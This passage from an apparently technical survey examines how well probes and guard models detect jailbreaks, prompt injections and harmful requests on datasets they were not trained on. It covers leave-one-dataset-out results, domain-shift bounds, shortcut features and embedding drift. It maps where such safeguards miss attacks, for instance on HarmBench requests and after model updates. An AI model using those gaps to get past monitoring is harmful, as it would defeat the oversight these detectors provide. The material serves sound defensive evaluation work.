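| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

For single-class datasets, the gaps are easier to understand as error rates. The probe missed 0.5% of Mosscap's attacks when it had trained on others like them, and 20.6% when it had not. On Enron's emails, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

The first accuracy column uses the official test sets, and the second uses the prompts in Fomin's benchmark. For Mosscap, the first has 27,728 prompts and the second has 10,114. The difference matters most for Deepset, whose official test set has only 116 prompts. With so few prompts, its accuracy of 80.2% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the 2.5-point gap could be chance. The four largest gaps are too large to be chance.

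A gap can also come from the labels. The probe reached 94.5% on Jayavibhav when its training data included examples from that dataset, so the labels must follow some pattern the probe can learn, but it did not learn that pattern from the other datasets. Either Jayavibhav's attacks look different, or its creators drew the line between harmful and harmless somewhere else. LODO cannot distinguish between these explanations, but relabelling a sample under the training rule would help to do so. Deepset is a more obvious candidate for a difference in definitions, because Fomin lists political bias among the attacks in Deepset but not in any other dataset.

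ProtectAI Guard v2, a detector trained for the narrower task of detecting prompt injection, flagged all of the password-extraction attempts and none of the direct harmful requests. Those direct requests contain no injection, so the 0% score reflects the choice of test more than the quality of the detector.

### Datasets of the same attack type

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the LODO test with the same 18 datasets and 11 more. The table compares their linear probe with Fomin's on the seven datasets that belong to a single attack type. Results are recall unless marked as accuracy.

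| Attack type | Dataset | Fomin, 18 datasets | David and colleagues, 29 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | AdvBench | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| Direct requests | HarmBench | 42.8% | 43.0% |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | 78.6% (accuracy) | 85.7% |
| Jailbreaks | Yanismiraoui | 55.8% | 56.0% |
| Indirect injection | InjecAgent | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Indirect injection | LLMail-Inject | 71.4% | 79.0% |
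| Indirect injection | BIPIA | 63.1% (accuracy) | 40.4% (accuracy) |

In Fomin's results, the best and worst datasets differ by 48 points for direct requests, 36 for indirect injection and 23 for jailbreaks. The datasets are large enough that chance cannot explain much of these gaps. With 400 prompts, HarmBench's 42.8% has a margin of error of about 5 points. A team that tested its probe only on AdvBench would conclude that it handles direct requests well and would miss its poor performance on HarmBench.

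Recall on HarmBench depends partly on where the probe reads the model's activations. Fomin normally read them at the end of the user's message. Reading them a few tokens later, just before the model's answer would begin, raised recall on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% and on AdvBench from 90.8% to 97.7%. The same change cut recall on LLMail-Inject from 71.4% to 29.1%. No layer or position that Fomin tried was best for every dataset. HarmBench remained difficult with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on which two probes found 45.5% and 51.7% of the HarmBench prompts.

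The probe was only 63.1% accurate on BIPIA. About 95% of BIPIA's prompts contain an attack, so flagging every prompt would be about 95% accurate. A lower threshold would catch more of the attacks, but the probe was also poor at ranking attacks above harmless prompts, with an AUC of only 0.655.

Recall on InjecAgent varied widely across probes. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the dataset's attacks, but the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Among the five probes that David and colleagues trained on the same Llama model, recall ranged from 6.6% to 100%. A score on one dataset therefore also depends on the model and the probe.

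Ready-made detectors also catch some attack types better than others. Fomin compared the probe with Meta's LlamaGuard, setting the threshold for each to give a 3.0% false-positive rate on the harmless datasets. LlamaGuard found 97.4% of the direct requests and 27.4% of the indirect injections. The probe found 63.9% of the direct requests and 60.4% of the indirect injections. Fomin also prompted Llama-3.1-8B itself to judge prompts, using four different sets of instructions. Recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, but the version with 93% recall also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

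### Leaving out a whole attack type

In leave-one-category-out (LOCO) testing, the classifier trains without any of the datasets in a category. For example, when AdvBench is the test set, the training data also excludes HarmBench. Comparing LOCO with leave-one-dataset-out testing shows how much training on other datasets of the same type helps.

| Category left out | Accuracy under LODO | Accuracy under LOCO |
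|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injection | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For direct requests, training on either AdvBench or HarmBench helped a great deal with the other. Fomin found that the two datasets lie close together in the model's activations, which probably explains this. For indirect injection, training on the other datasets of that type added almost nothing to accuracy on average. Accuracy on LLMail-Inject rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were left out of training, so it must have fallen on at least one of those two when the other indirect injection datasets were left out. It is therefore hard to predict how well a classifier will do on a new indirect injection dataset just from knowing that it trained on others.

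The small drop for jailbreaks is harder to interpret. Qualifire and Jayavibhav also contain jailbreaks, and Fomin seems to have left them in the training data, so the training data probably always included some jailbreaks. Differences of a point or two in this table also mean little, because Fomin's results for the individual datasets imply an accuracy of about 67.7% for indirect injection under LODO, 5 points higher than the figure given here.

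Other researchers have held out attack types and got much better results. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT to detect jailbreaks and held out five attack types one at a time. Recall was 100% for two types that claim special privileges or powers, 96% for both simulated jailbreaking and prompts that ask the model to play a character, and 92% for appeals to ethics. On random splits, recall was 98.3%.

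These types were new to the classifier, but about 95% of the jailbreaks and nearly all of the harmless prompts came from the same collection. Hawkins and colleagues had labelled only a small part of the jailbreaks by type, so they trained other classifiers, with accuracies above 80%, to label the rest. Some prompts of the type they meant to leave out probably stayed in the training data under a wrong label. The experiment shows that BERT can recognise a new type of jailbreak from a familiar source, but not how well it would do on a new source, which seems to have been the harder problem in Fomin's tests.

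Two recent papers reach opposite conclusions about detecting new attack types, perhaps partly because of how they built their test sets. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), accuracy was 100% on a random split and averaged 75.5% with three attack types held out. The random split was unusually easy because the prompts were built from shared templates, and 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out in turn each of four families of attacks that try to reveal a model's hidden instructions, and its detector averaged 99.98% recall with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts in training and testing came from a random split of one pool, so a detector that had learned to recognise that pool and flag anything else could have got the same result.

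### Why a pooled AUC can mislead

The 0.912 is a pooled AUC, which Fomin calculated from the combined scores of all 17 rounds. Each dataset's scores come from a different classifier, though, so a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

Suppose a team holds out two small datasets, A and B, one at a time, and tests a separate classifier on each. Both classifiers rank the prompts perfectly, but the one tested on A gives higher scores overall.

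| Test data | Scores of harmful prompts | Scores of harmless prompts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |
| A and B pooled | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 |

The pooled list contains 16 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 12 of them. Each of the other four combines a harmful prompt from B with a harmless prompt from A, and different classifiers scored the two prompts. Pooling therefore lowers the AUC from 1 to 0.75, even though there are no ranking errors within either dataset.

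Pooling can also raise the AUC. If A contained only attacks that scored about 0.9, and B only office emails that scored about 0.1, the pooled AUC would be 1, but it would not show whether either classifier could separate attacks from harmless emails.

In Fomin's benchmark, the published dataset sizes imply that only about 2% of the harmful–harmless pairs come from the same dataset, so nearly the whole figure reflects comparisons between datasets. Cross-validation also pools scores, but its random splits give each classifier almost the same training data, so their scores should be comparable. Pooling could therefore explain some of the 8.4-point gap.

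David and colleagues calculated both a pooled AUC and an average across datasets for the seven of their 29 datasets that contained both harmful and harmless prompts. Their linear probe, the most similar to Fomin's, had a pooled AUC of 0.796 and an average of 0.814. For a probe with a small neural network, the figures were 0.747 and 0.844. A probe that weights parts of the prompt by importance had the best average of their five probes, at 0.918, but ranked third by pooled AUC. For a linear probe, then, pooling probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. Fomin's accuracy figures also suggest this, since they do not depend on comparing scores across datasets. On the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, accuracy was 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation.

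Scores shift between rounds partly because removing a dataset changes the balance of the training data. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied the extreme case of leaving out one item at a time. Leaving out a harmful item slightly lowers the share of harmful examples in training, so the classifier gives that item a slightly lower score, while a harmless item gets a slightly higher one. Logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.23 on random data, where a fair test would give 0.5.

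LODO can shift the class balance much further. Based on the published dataset sizes, 41% of the training prompts are harmful when Mosscap is left out, and 52% when Dolly is. Fomin compensated by giving the harmful and harmless classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this effect. A team that copies the procedure without this weighting could get a pooled AUC that is too low. David and colleagues used the same weighting and still found large differences between pooled and average AUCs, so class balance is not the only cause.

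Averaging the AUCs of individual datasets avoids the problem but has drawbacks. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that averages vary a lot when the datasets are small. An average also gives a dataset of 500 prompts as much influence as one of 10,000, whereas a pooled figure favours the large ones. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) adds that researchers should not treat the results of separate rounds as independent repetitions, because the rounds share most of their training data. With only 17 datasets, reporting every result seems better than relying on either summary.

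### When a dataset has only attacks or only harmless prompts

Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only one class, so AUC can't be calculated for each of them separately. InjecAgent, for example, contains only attacks hidden in tool outputs. The probe's 98.9% recall on it could mean that the probe recognises injected instructions or that it flags almost any conversation in which a model calls a tool. None of Fomin's five harmless datasets consists of tool calls, so we can't tell which from the benchmark.

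David and colleagues added two harmless tool-use datasets. When they held out APIGen-MT, a collection of ordinary conversations with tool calls, the linear probe flagged 99.6% of the conversations. When they held out xLAM, it flagged 92.7% of the harmless prompts. These false alarms show that a linear probe trained by this method can treat harmless tool use as an attack, even when its training data includes another collection of harmless tool use. They do not prove that the probe achieved perfect recall on InjecAgent by flagging tool use rather than attacks, because that result comes from a different round.

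As a partial remedy, David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared the attacks in each dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts, taken from Dolly, OpenOrca and two similar collections. This gave an AUC for all nine datasets that contain attacks, although only four also contain harmless prompts. For a plain probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.983 on AdvBench and 0.809 on HarmBench. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the shared pool, recall was 77.7% on AdvBench and 24.2% on HarmBench. The probe ranks many HarmBench requests below ordinary harmless prompts, so the difference between the two datasets is not just an effect of using 0.5 as the threshold.

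The shared pool does not make the scores fully comparable, because the attacks and the harmless prompts are still scored by classifiers trained in different rounds. David and Fomin acknowledge this and trust differences between probes more than the absolute values. A stricter design would keep the harmless pool out of training in every round and have each round's classifier score the whole pool.

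Even that would not settle which harmless prompts to use. On Jayavibhav, the AUC against the shared pool was 0.954, yet Fomin's accuracy on that dataset was only 69.1%, and a better threshold would hardly have improved its F1. The most likely explanation is that Jayavibhav's own harmless prompts are harder to tell from attacks than the everyday questions in the shared pool are, so testing against the pool hides that difficulty.

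### Duplicates, lopsided test sets and sources that are not new

Holding out a dataset is a weaker test if copies of its prompts remain in the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had an exact copy in another dataset. All of these were harmless prompts in the purely harmless datasets, such as common instructions and email headers. No attack appeared in more than one dataset, so duplicates don't inflate the recall figures. But the false-positive rates for some harmless datasets may be too low, because the probe had trained on some of the test prompts. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap between cross-validation and LODO, if it changed anything.

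The 10.5% figure counts only exact copies, so it leaves out prompts that are similar but not identical. Two datasets can also share templates. For example, Gandalf and Mosscap share a system prompt.

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts needs checking too. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained jailbreak detectors on four sources and tested them on five others. The test set had 3,196 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, so it was 97% harmful. Their best detector on this test, a small language model called Mamba-130M, had an F1 of 0.981, but flagging every prompt would have scored 0.985. They point this out and argue that Mamba still separates the two classes, but its precision of 98.7% and recall of 97.5% imply that it flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. A simple word-count classifier had an F1 of 0.424 because it missed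 73% of the attacks, but it flagged only about 7 of the harmless prompts.

The five test sources also may not have been new to Mamba. The paper describes a single version of the model for all of its tests, and that version's training data included disguised copies of prompts from a random mix of all nine sources. The word-count classifiers trained only on the four training sources. If Mamba trained on prompts from the test sources, its advantage over the word-count classifiers would be little evidence that it performs better on new data.

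### Seven attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources. The best of them improved the overall leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) result by 0.7 points.

That method, which Fomin tried only on Gemma, deleted 22 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets. Another method trained the classifier alongside a second network that predicted each prompt's dataset, and penalised the classifier when the dataset was easy to predict. It gained 0.4 points, but the results for individual datasets varied considerably between training runs. Three methods that gave more weight to small datasets or less common attack types lowered the result by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Giving harmful and harmless prompts equal weight within each dataset made no difference.

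The most informative failure was a method that removed the 16 directions in the model's activations that best predicted which dataset a prompt came from. This lowered the overall result by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions barely changed it. Recall rose by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing the directions should have helped or done nothing if they carried only irrelevant information. Information about source and harm therefore seems to overlap in the activations, so deleting one damages the other. Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings, and better-tuned versions of these methods might help more.

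Adding datasets did not reliably help either. David and colleagues used 11 more datasets than Fomin and found nearly identical recall on HarmBench and Yanismiraoui, but 23 points lower accuracy on BIPIA. However, only three of the new datasets contain attacks, and the team trained its probe somewhat differently, so this comparison is a weak test of whether more varied attacks would help.

David and Fomin had more success when they added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. Averaged over the nine datasets with attacks, the AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. On HarmBench, the Llama probe's AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.911. Asking the model to sort the message into classes called A and B, with no explanation, worked nearly as well on average, so the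 benefit does not seem to come from telling the model what to look for. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, naming the real classes gave clearly better recall on Llama and Gemma.

### What LODO establishes

LODO shows that a near-perfect cross-validation score did not carry over to new datasets on any of the four models, but not why. Fomin removed the shortcut features identified in one Llama probe and the AUC hardly changed, so the paper does not claim that those shortcuts cause the gap. Different labelling rules, unfamiliar formats and harder attacks could all contribute, in proportions that probably vary by dataset.

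For a team expecting a new attack dataset, the spread of results is more useful than the average. On the six datasets that contain only attacks, the probe's recall ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%, with a median of about 75%. Recall on a seventh could easily fall anywhere in that range or outside it, and knowing the attack type would not narrow the estimate much. LODO is still a much better guide than cross-validation, which gave every model an AUC above 0.99, and for a simple probe it takes only a few minutes of computing per dataset. But no fixed dataset can measure how a classifier will do against an attacker who keeps rewording a prompt until it gets through.

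## Comparing datasets in feature space

A team can run its classifier on a new collection of jailbreaks within minutes, but it can't score the results until people have labelled the texts. It could avoid the labelling by comparing the new texts' activations in a language model with those of the training data. Larochelle and Khoury's measure counted only exact word matches, whereas two texts with similar meanings can have similar activations even if they share no words. If the new texts' activations are close to those of the training data, it seems reasonable to expect the classifier to work on them.

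Early evidence suggests that probes may fail to detect harm in new datasets even when harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters in a model's activations. Researchers had taken such clusters as evidence that probes could detect harm, but *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probes did badly on new datasets.

### Four ways to measure distance

A text's activations are a list of numbers, so each text is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The simplest way to compare two datasets is mean cosine similarity, which is the average cosine between each text in one dataset and each text in the other. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin found an average of 0.751 for texts from the same dataset and 0.662 for texts from different ones.

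Two points can have a high cosine similarity and still differ in a way that changes the classifier's output. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first feature, but a classifier that flags positive values of the second feature would flag only the first point.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text lies from the centre of a group, relative to the group's own spread:

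distance(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the group's average and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose the harmless training texts are centred on (0, 0) and have two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A text at (10, 0) then has a distance of 1 and a text at (0, 10) has a distance of 10, although both are the same straight-line distance from the centre.

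A team can use a text's distance to the nearest class centre as a warning that the text is unlike the training data. It can also assign each text to the class with the closer centre, which Fomin tried as an alternative to the probe. In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) tests, this method was 76.0% accurate overall, compared with 81.8% for the probe. It did better on Enron's emails (92.7% against 82.6%) but far worse on the injected emails in LLMail-Inject (34.0% against 71.4%).

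Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the full spread of two datasets. It uses a kernel, a function k that equals 1 for identical texts and falls towards 0 as texts move apart:

MMD² = (average k within the old data) + (average k within the new data) − 2 × (average k between old and new)

Suppose that, on a single feature, two old texts have the values 0 and 2 and two new texts both have the value 1. Both datasets average 1, so comparing their averages would show no difference. With the kernel k(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)²), the average k is 0.51 within the old data, 1 within the new data and 0.37 between them, so MMD² is about 0.77. A kernel that falls too slowly with distance misses fine differences, and one that falls too quickly makes every text look unlike every other.

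The last method is to train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. The team marks old texts 0 and new texts 1, trains on some of them and tests on the rest. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy means the classifier can't distinguish the datasets, and 100% means it always can. A classifier that is too weak may score near 50% even when the datasets differ. In tests on driving data, *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) found that accuracy depended on the type of classifier, and that it fell substantially with little training data when the datasets differed only slightly.

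Fomin's dataset-identity classifier applies the same idea to 18 datasets at once. Its accuracy was 96.6% on features that a second network extracted from the activations, and 89.1% on the raw activations that the main probe uses. If nearly every dataset is this easy to recognise, a new one probably will be too, whether or not the harm classifier works on it.

### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data:

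error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how different the two datasets' inputs are, on a scale from 0 to 2. λ is the lowest value that any single classifier from a given family, such as all linear probes, can achieve for the sum of its errors on the old and new datasets.

The proof is short. Call the team's classifier h and the best shared classifier h*.

1. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
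2. By the definition of d, the rate at which they disagree can rise by at most ½d between the old data and the new.
3. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding up these rates gives the bound.

The divergence is closely related to the accuracy of a classifier that tells the datasets apart. For a slightly simpler version of d, Ben-David and colleagues show that, with equal numbers of old and new texts,

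d = 2 × (1 − 2 × error rate of the best such classifier)

An accuracy of 75% gives a d of 1, and 95% gives 1.8. For linear probes, the d in the bound is at least this large. With datasets as recognisable as Fomin's, ½d would therefore be around 0.9, so the bound would allow the harm classifier to be wrong on 90% of the new texts even if the other two terms were zero.

The full theorem also includes an allowance for estimating d from a sample. For a linear probe with 4,096 features and 10,000 texts from each dataset, the allowance is about 11, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 260 million texts from each dataset, so a team can't realistically get a guarantee for its probe this way. The allowance is a worst-case figure, however, and a rough estimate of d can be informative with far fewer texts.

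More data can fix the problem with the allowance, but nobody can calculate λ without labels for the new data, because it depends on the best shared classifier's error rate on that data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the same point about bounds of this kind in general. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if both datasets follow the same labelling rule and the rule belongs to the family of classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that moves from one group of users to a new user, whose email is different even though people broadly agree on what counts as spam. The creators of harmful-content datasets agree much less about what counts as harmful, so assuming a small λ is riskier for these datasets.

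Showing that λ is small requires labels for the new dataset. When Fomin's training data included Jayavibhav, the probe labelled 94.5% of that dataset's test prompts correctly and did even better on four of the other five test sets, so one linear rule can fit Jayavibhav and most of the other data fairly well. By the bound, most of the drop to 69.1% under LODO must then come from differences in the inputs, although these may include kinds of prompt that only Jayavibhav's creators had to label.

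### Two cases where distance misleads

Suppose a new dataset contains the same 1,000 posts as the old one but uses the label 1 for safe posts instead of harmful ones. Every measure of distance between the two sets of inputs is zero, yet a classifier that is always right on the old labels is always wrong on the new ones. Any classifier's error rates on the two datasets add up to 1, so λ is 1.

Suppose the old dataset contains requests in English and the new one has the same requests in Portuguese, labelled by the same rule. The classifier relies on a feature that responds to requests in either language for help with a crime, and it gives no weight to a second feature that records the language. The second feature makes the datasets easy to tell apart, but the classifier makes no errors on either.

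| Case | Accuracy at telling the datasets apart | ½d | λ | Limit on new error | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same posts, opposite labels | 50% | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Translated requests, same rule | 100% | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The bound is correct in both cases and gives the same limit, but the actual errors are at opposite extremes.

Partial reversals of the labels are more common than total ones, which are rare. For example, 200 of the 1,000 posts might contain casual slurs, which one team of annotators counts as harmful and another doesn't. A classifier that matches one team's labels perfectly will then have a 20% error rate on the other's, even though the distance between the datasets is still zero. Some methods try to correct for a shift by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new data. They can't help here because comparing the inputs gives no information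 about how to correct for the shift when only the labels have changed, as *Available Guardrails* (2026) points out.

The translation example depends on the language feature having a weight of 0. Since every training prompt was in English, the training data gave no evidence about what that weight should be. If it were 0.1 and the translations moved the feature by 50, every z would rise by 5, enough to push most prompts over the threshold. The distance between the datasets is the same whether the weight is 0 or 0.1. A change in prevalence alone can also create distance. A dataset that is 90% attacks will have a different average from one that is 10% attacks, even if both contain the same kinds of attacks and harmless texts.

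### Two similar datasets with very different recall

Closeness in feature space can mislead on real data as well. Fomin found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of direct harmful requests, cluster tightly in activation space, with a similarity of 0.625 within the category and 0.550 with other categories. Yet the probe's recall was 48 points higher on AdvBench than on HarmBench.

Each dataset was in the training data when the other was the test set. Mean cosine similarity and MMD give the same value whichever dataset comes first, so neither can predict high recall in one direction and low recall in the other.

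The similarity was somewhat informative, since training on either dataset improved performance on the other. But it did not show how high recall would be, even with that training.

The method that uses only distances to the class centres had an even larger gap, finding 94.4% of the AdvBench prompts and 38.2% of the HarmBench prompts. Most HarmBench prompts were closer to the harmless centre, despite their similarity to AdvBench. This can happen because mean similarity averages over all the features, while the choice between the two classes may depend on a few of them.

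### Can we remove the dataset's identity?

If some directions in the activations mainly identify the source, deleting them might leave a space where closeness is more informative. Fomin looked for such directions by training a linear classifier to recognise the datasets and taking the 16 directions that accounted for most of its weights. If V is a matrix whose columns are those directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the adjusted activations are

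h′ = h − VVᵀh

A harm classifier trained on h′ can't use any information along those 16 directions.

In the LODO results, this raised recall on LLMail-Inject, lowered it on InjecAgent and reduced overall accuracy by 1.75 points. Fomin also found that 9.2% of the harm classifier's weight lay along the dataset-identifying directions, compared with about 0.4% for 16 random directions out of 4,096.

Most of the classifier's weight therefore lies outside the directions that identify the dataset, but the classifier still depends on those directions far more than chance would explain. A team with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't know whether removing them would help or hurt. Fomin considers the overlap consistent with entanglement between source and harm, but doesn't take it as proof that one causes errors in detecting the other.

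### Features that depend on particular datasets

Fomin also looked for shortcuts among individual features. Single activations are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any text. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable idea, such as role-play or chemical synthesis. The sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, with about 47 active at a time.

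Fomin trained a harm classifier on these features, retrained it with each dataset left out in turn, and calculated each feature's coefficient retention:

retention = the smallest value of (weight with one dataset left out ÷ weight with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.4 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. Its retention is the lowest of these weights divided by the full weight, or 0.4 ÷ 2.0 = 0.2. A value near 1 means the weight never falls much, and a negative value means leaving out one dataset reverses its sign.

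Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it was 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. With the cut-off at 0.5, the Llama share also rose from 25% among the top 20 features to 43% among the top 200.

Some of the shortcuts would be hard to find by checking whether a feature is more active on harmful texts. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

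However, a feature with low retention may still be related to harm. Mosscap is the benchmark's main source of password-extraction attacks, so a feature that correctly recognised them could lose most of its weight when Mosscap was left out. Mosscap accounts for six of the features that Fomin labelled as shortcuts, and some of those might correctly recognise password extraction.

Deleting all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier lowered its average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently supplied much of the same information. Some individual datasets showed larger changes, including a gain of 2.8 points on Deepset and a loss of 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Retention can help a team decide which features to inspect, but Fomin's deletion test gives little reason to think that removing those features will make the classifier work on new data.

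### Estimating accuracy from the classifier's confidence

Another approach estimates accuracy from the classifier's scores on the unlabelled texts. A harmfulness score of 0.9 or 0.1 implies 90% confidence in the resulting label. The simplest estimate is the average confidence, but this works only if labels given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time on the new data too.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs labels only for the old data. A team using ATC measures the classifier's error rate on held-out old texts, then picks a confidence threshold t so that the share of those texts below t equals that error rate. The estimated error rate on the new data is the share of new texts with confidence below t.

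If a classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 old texts, the threshold t is set so that the 100 least confident answers fall below it, say at 0.7. If 250 of 1,000 new texts have a confidence below 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The method assumes only that the number of new texts below the threshold equals the number the classifier gets wrong, even if they aren't the same texts.

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 7.1 points. Estimates from average confidence were off by 16.8 points, or 11.0 after Garg and colleagues recalibrated the scores on old data. An image test is closer to the problem of known attack types from new sources. It used familiar categories of living things but included kinds that were absent from training, much like testing a classifier trained on some breeds of dog on other breeds. The error of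 one version of ATC rose from about 4 points on familiar kinds to 11 on new ones. On another image dataset, it reached 18.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this sort can work for every kind of shift. Without an assumption that determines how labels relate to inputs in the new data, a classifier could have different accuracies on the same unlabelled texts, depending on their true labels. In the example with opposite labels, ATC would give the same estimate for both datasets, although accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

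When harm is rare, even a correct estimate of accuracy may not show how well a classifier detects it. A classifier that confidently passes everything would have high accuracy but zero recall, and ATC could estimate that accuracy perfectly without showing the failure to detect harm.

### Tests on guard models

Many commercial guard models give only a yes or no, with no confidence score for a team to use. To work around this, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman at Microsoft (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) trained or prompted separate models to predict whether a guard's decision on a given text was right. They ran leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) tests of these predictions with 13 datasets and three guards.

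The guards' average accuracies were 58%, 68% and 69%. GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten examples, predicted whether their decisions were right with accuracies of up to 84%, 79% and 83%. It was acting as a second harm classifier, because a guard can give only two answers, so predicting whether its answer is right amounts to labelling the text again. Even the best versions of GPT-5.4 were wrong on about 16% to 21% of texts.

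GPT-5.4 gave only verdicts, so Faulkner and colleagues used smaller models to test estimated probabilities. They grouped decisions by their predicted chance of being right and compared that chance with the share that were right in each group. The average gap was at least 20 percentage points for every combination of model and guard. Errors in different groups can cancel, so an estimate of overall accuracy could be closer, but Faulkner and colleagues don't recommend relying on such an estimate.

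The predictions were more useful for ranking decisions by reliability. With the best rankings, a team could keep the top 24% to 36% of decisions with an error rate of at most 10%, compared with 33% to 44% for all decisions, and send the rest to people or a stronger model. However, the 10% cut-off was set using the true labels, which a team would lack on new data.

A few labels can improve these estimates considerably. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) estimated a summary of precision and recall for toxicity classifiers. With 20 labelled texts, the average error was 19.3 points. Adding 1,000 unlabelled texts through the paper's method reduced it to 10.9, about the same as the 10.7 points achieved with 100 labelled texts alone. Adding unlabelled texts to those 100 helped much less, reducing the error to 9.9 points.

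### When the features themselves move

Feature distances can change even when the texts stay the same. If a company updates the language model that supplies the activations, the same prompt will produce different activations, while the probe keeps its old weights. Researchers call this embedding drift. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated it with artificial changes.

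In one study, researchers scaled embeddings from two Qwen models to a length of 1 and trained logistic regressions on them to detect toxic comments. They then altered the embeddings of the test comments and left the classifiers unchanged. With a drift setting of about 0.02, the AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. Mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. A team that used mean confidence to estimate accuracy would have estimated 73%, but the true accuracy was about 52%.

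The changes may have been larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe a setting of 0.02 as turning each embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula for random noise adds a separate random number with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 dimensions. The combined noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which would turn the embedding by about 31 degrees. Moving every embedding by 0.02 in one shared direction would turn it by about 1 degree, but this would add nearly the same amount to every score, so it should hardly affect the AUC. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report a collapse for shared shifts as well, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their simulation.

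In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) compared probes before and after 16 public model updates, testing two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. But with the threshold fixed at a value that flagged about 1% of harmless prompts before the update, the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of the 18 comparisons. It rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. When version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model replaced version 0.1, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, although the probe ranked prompts almost as well as before.

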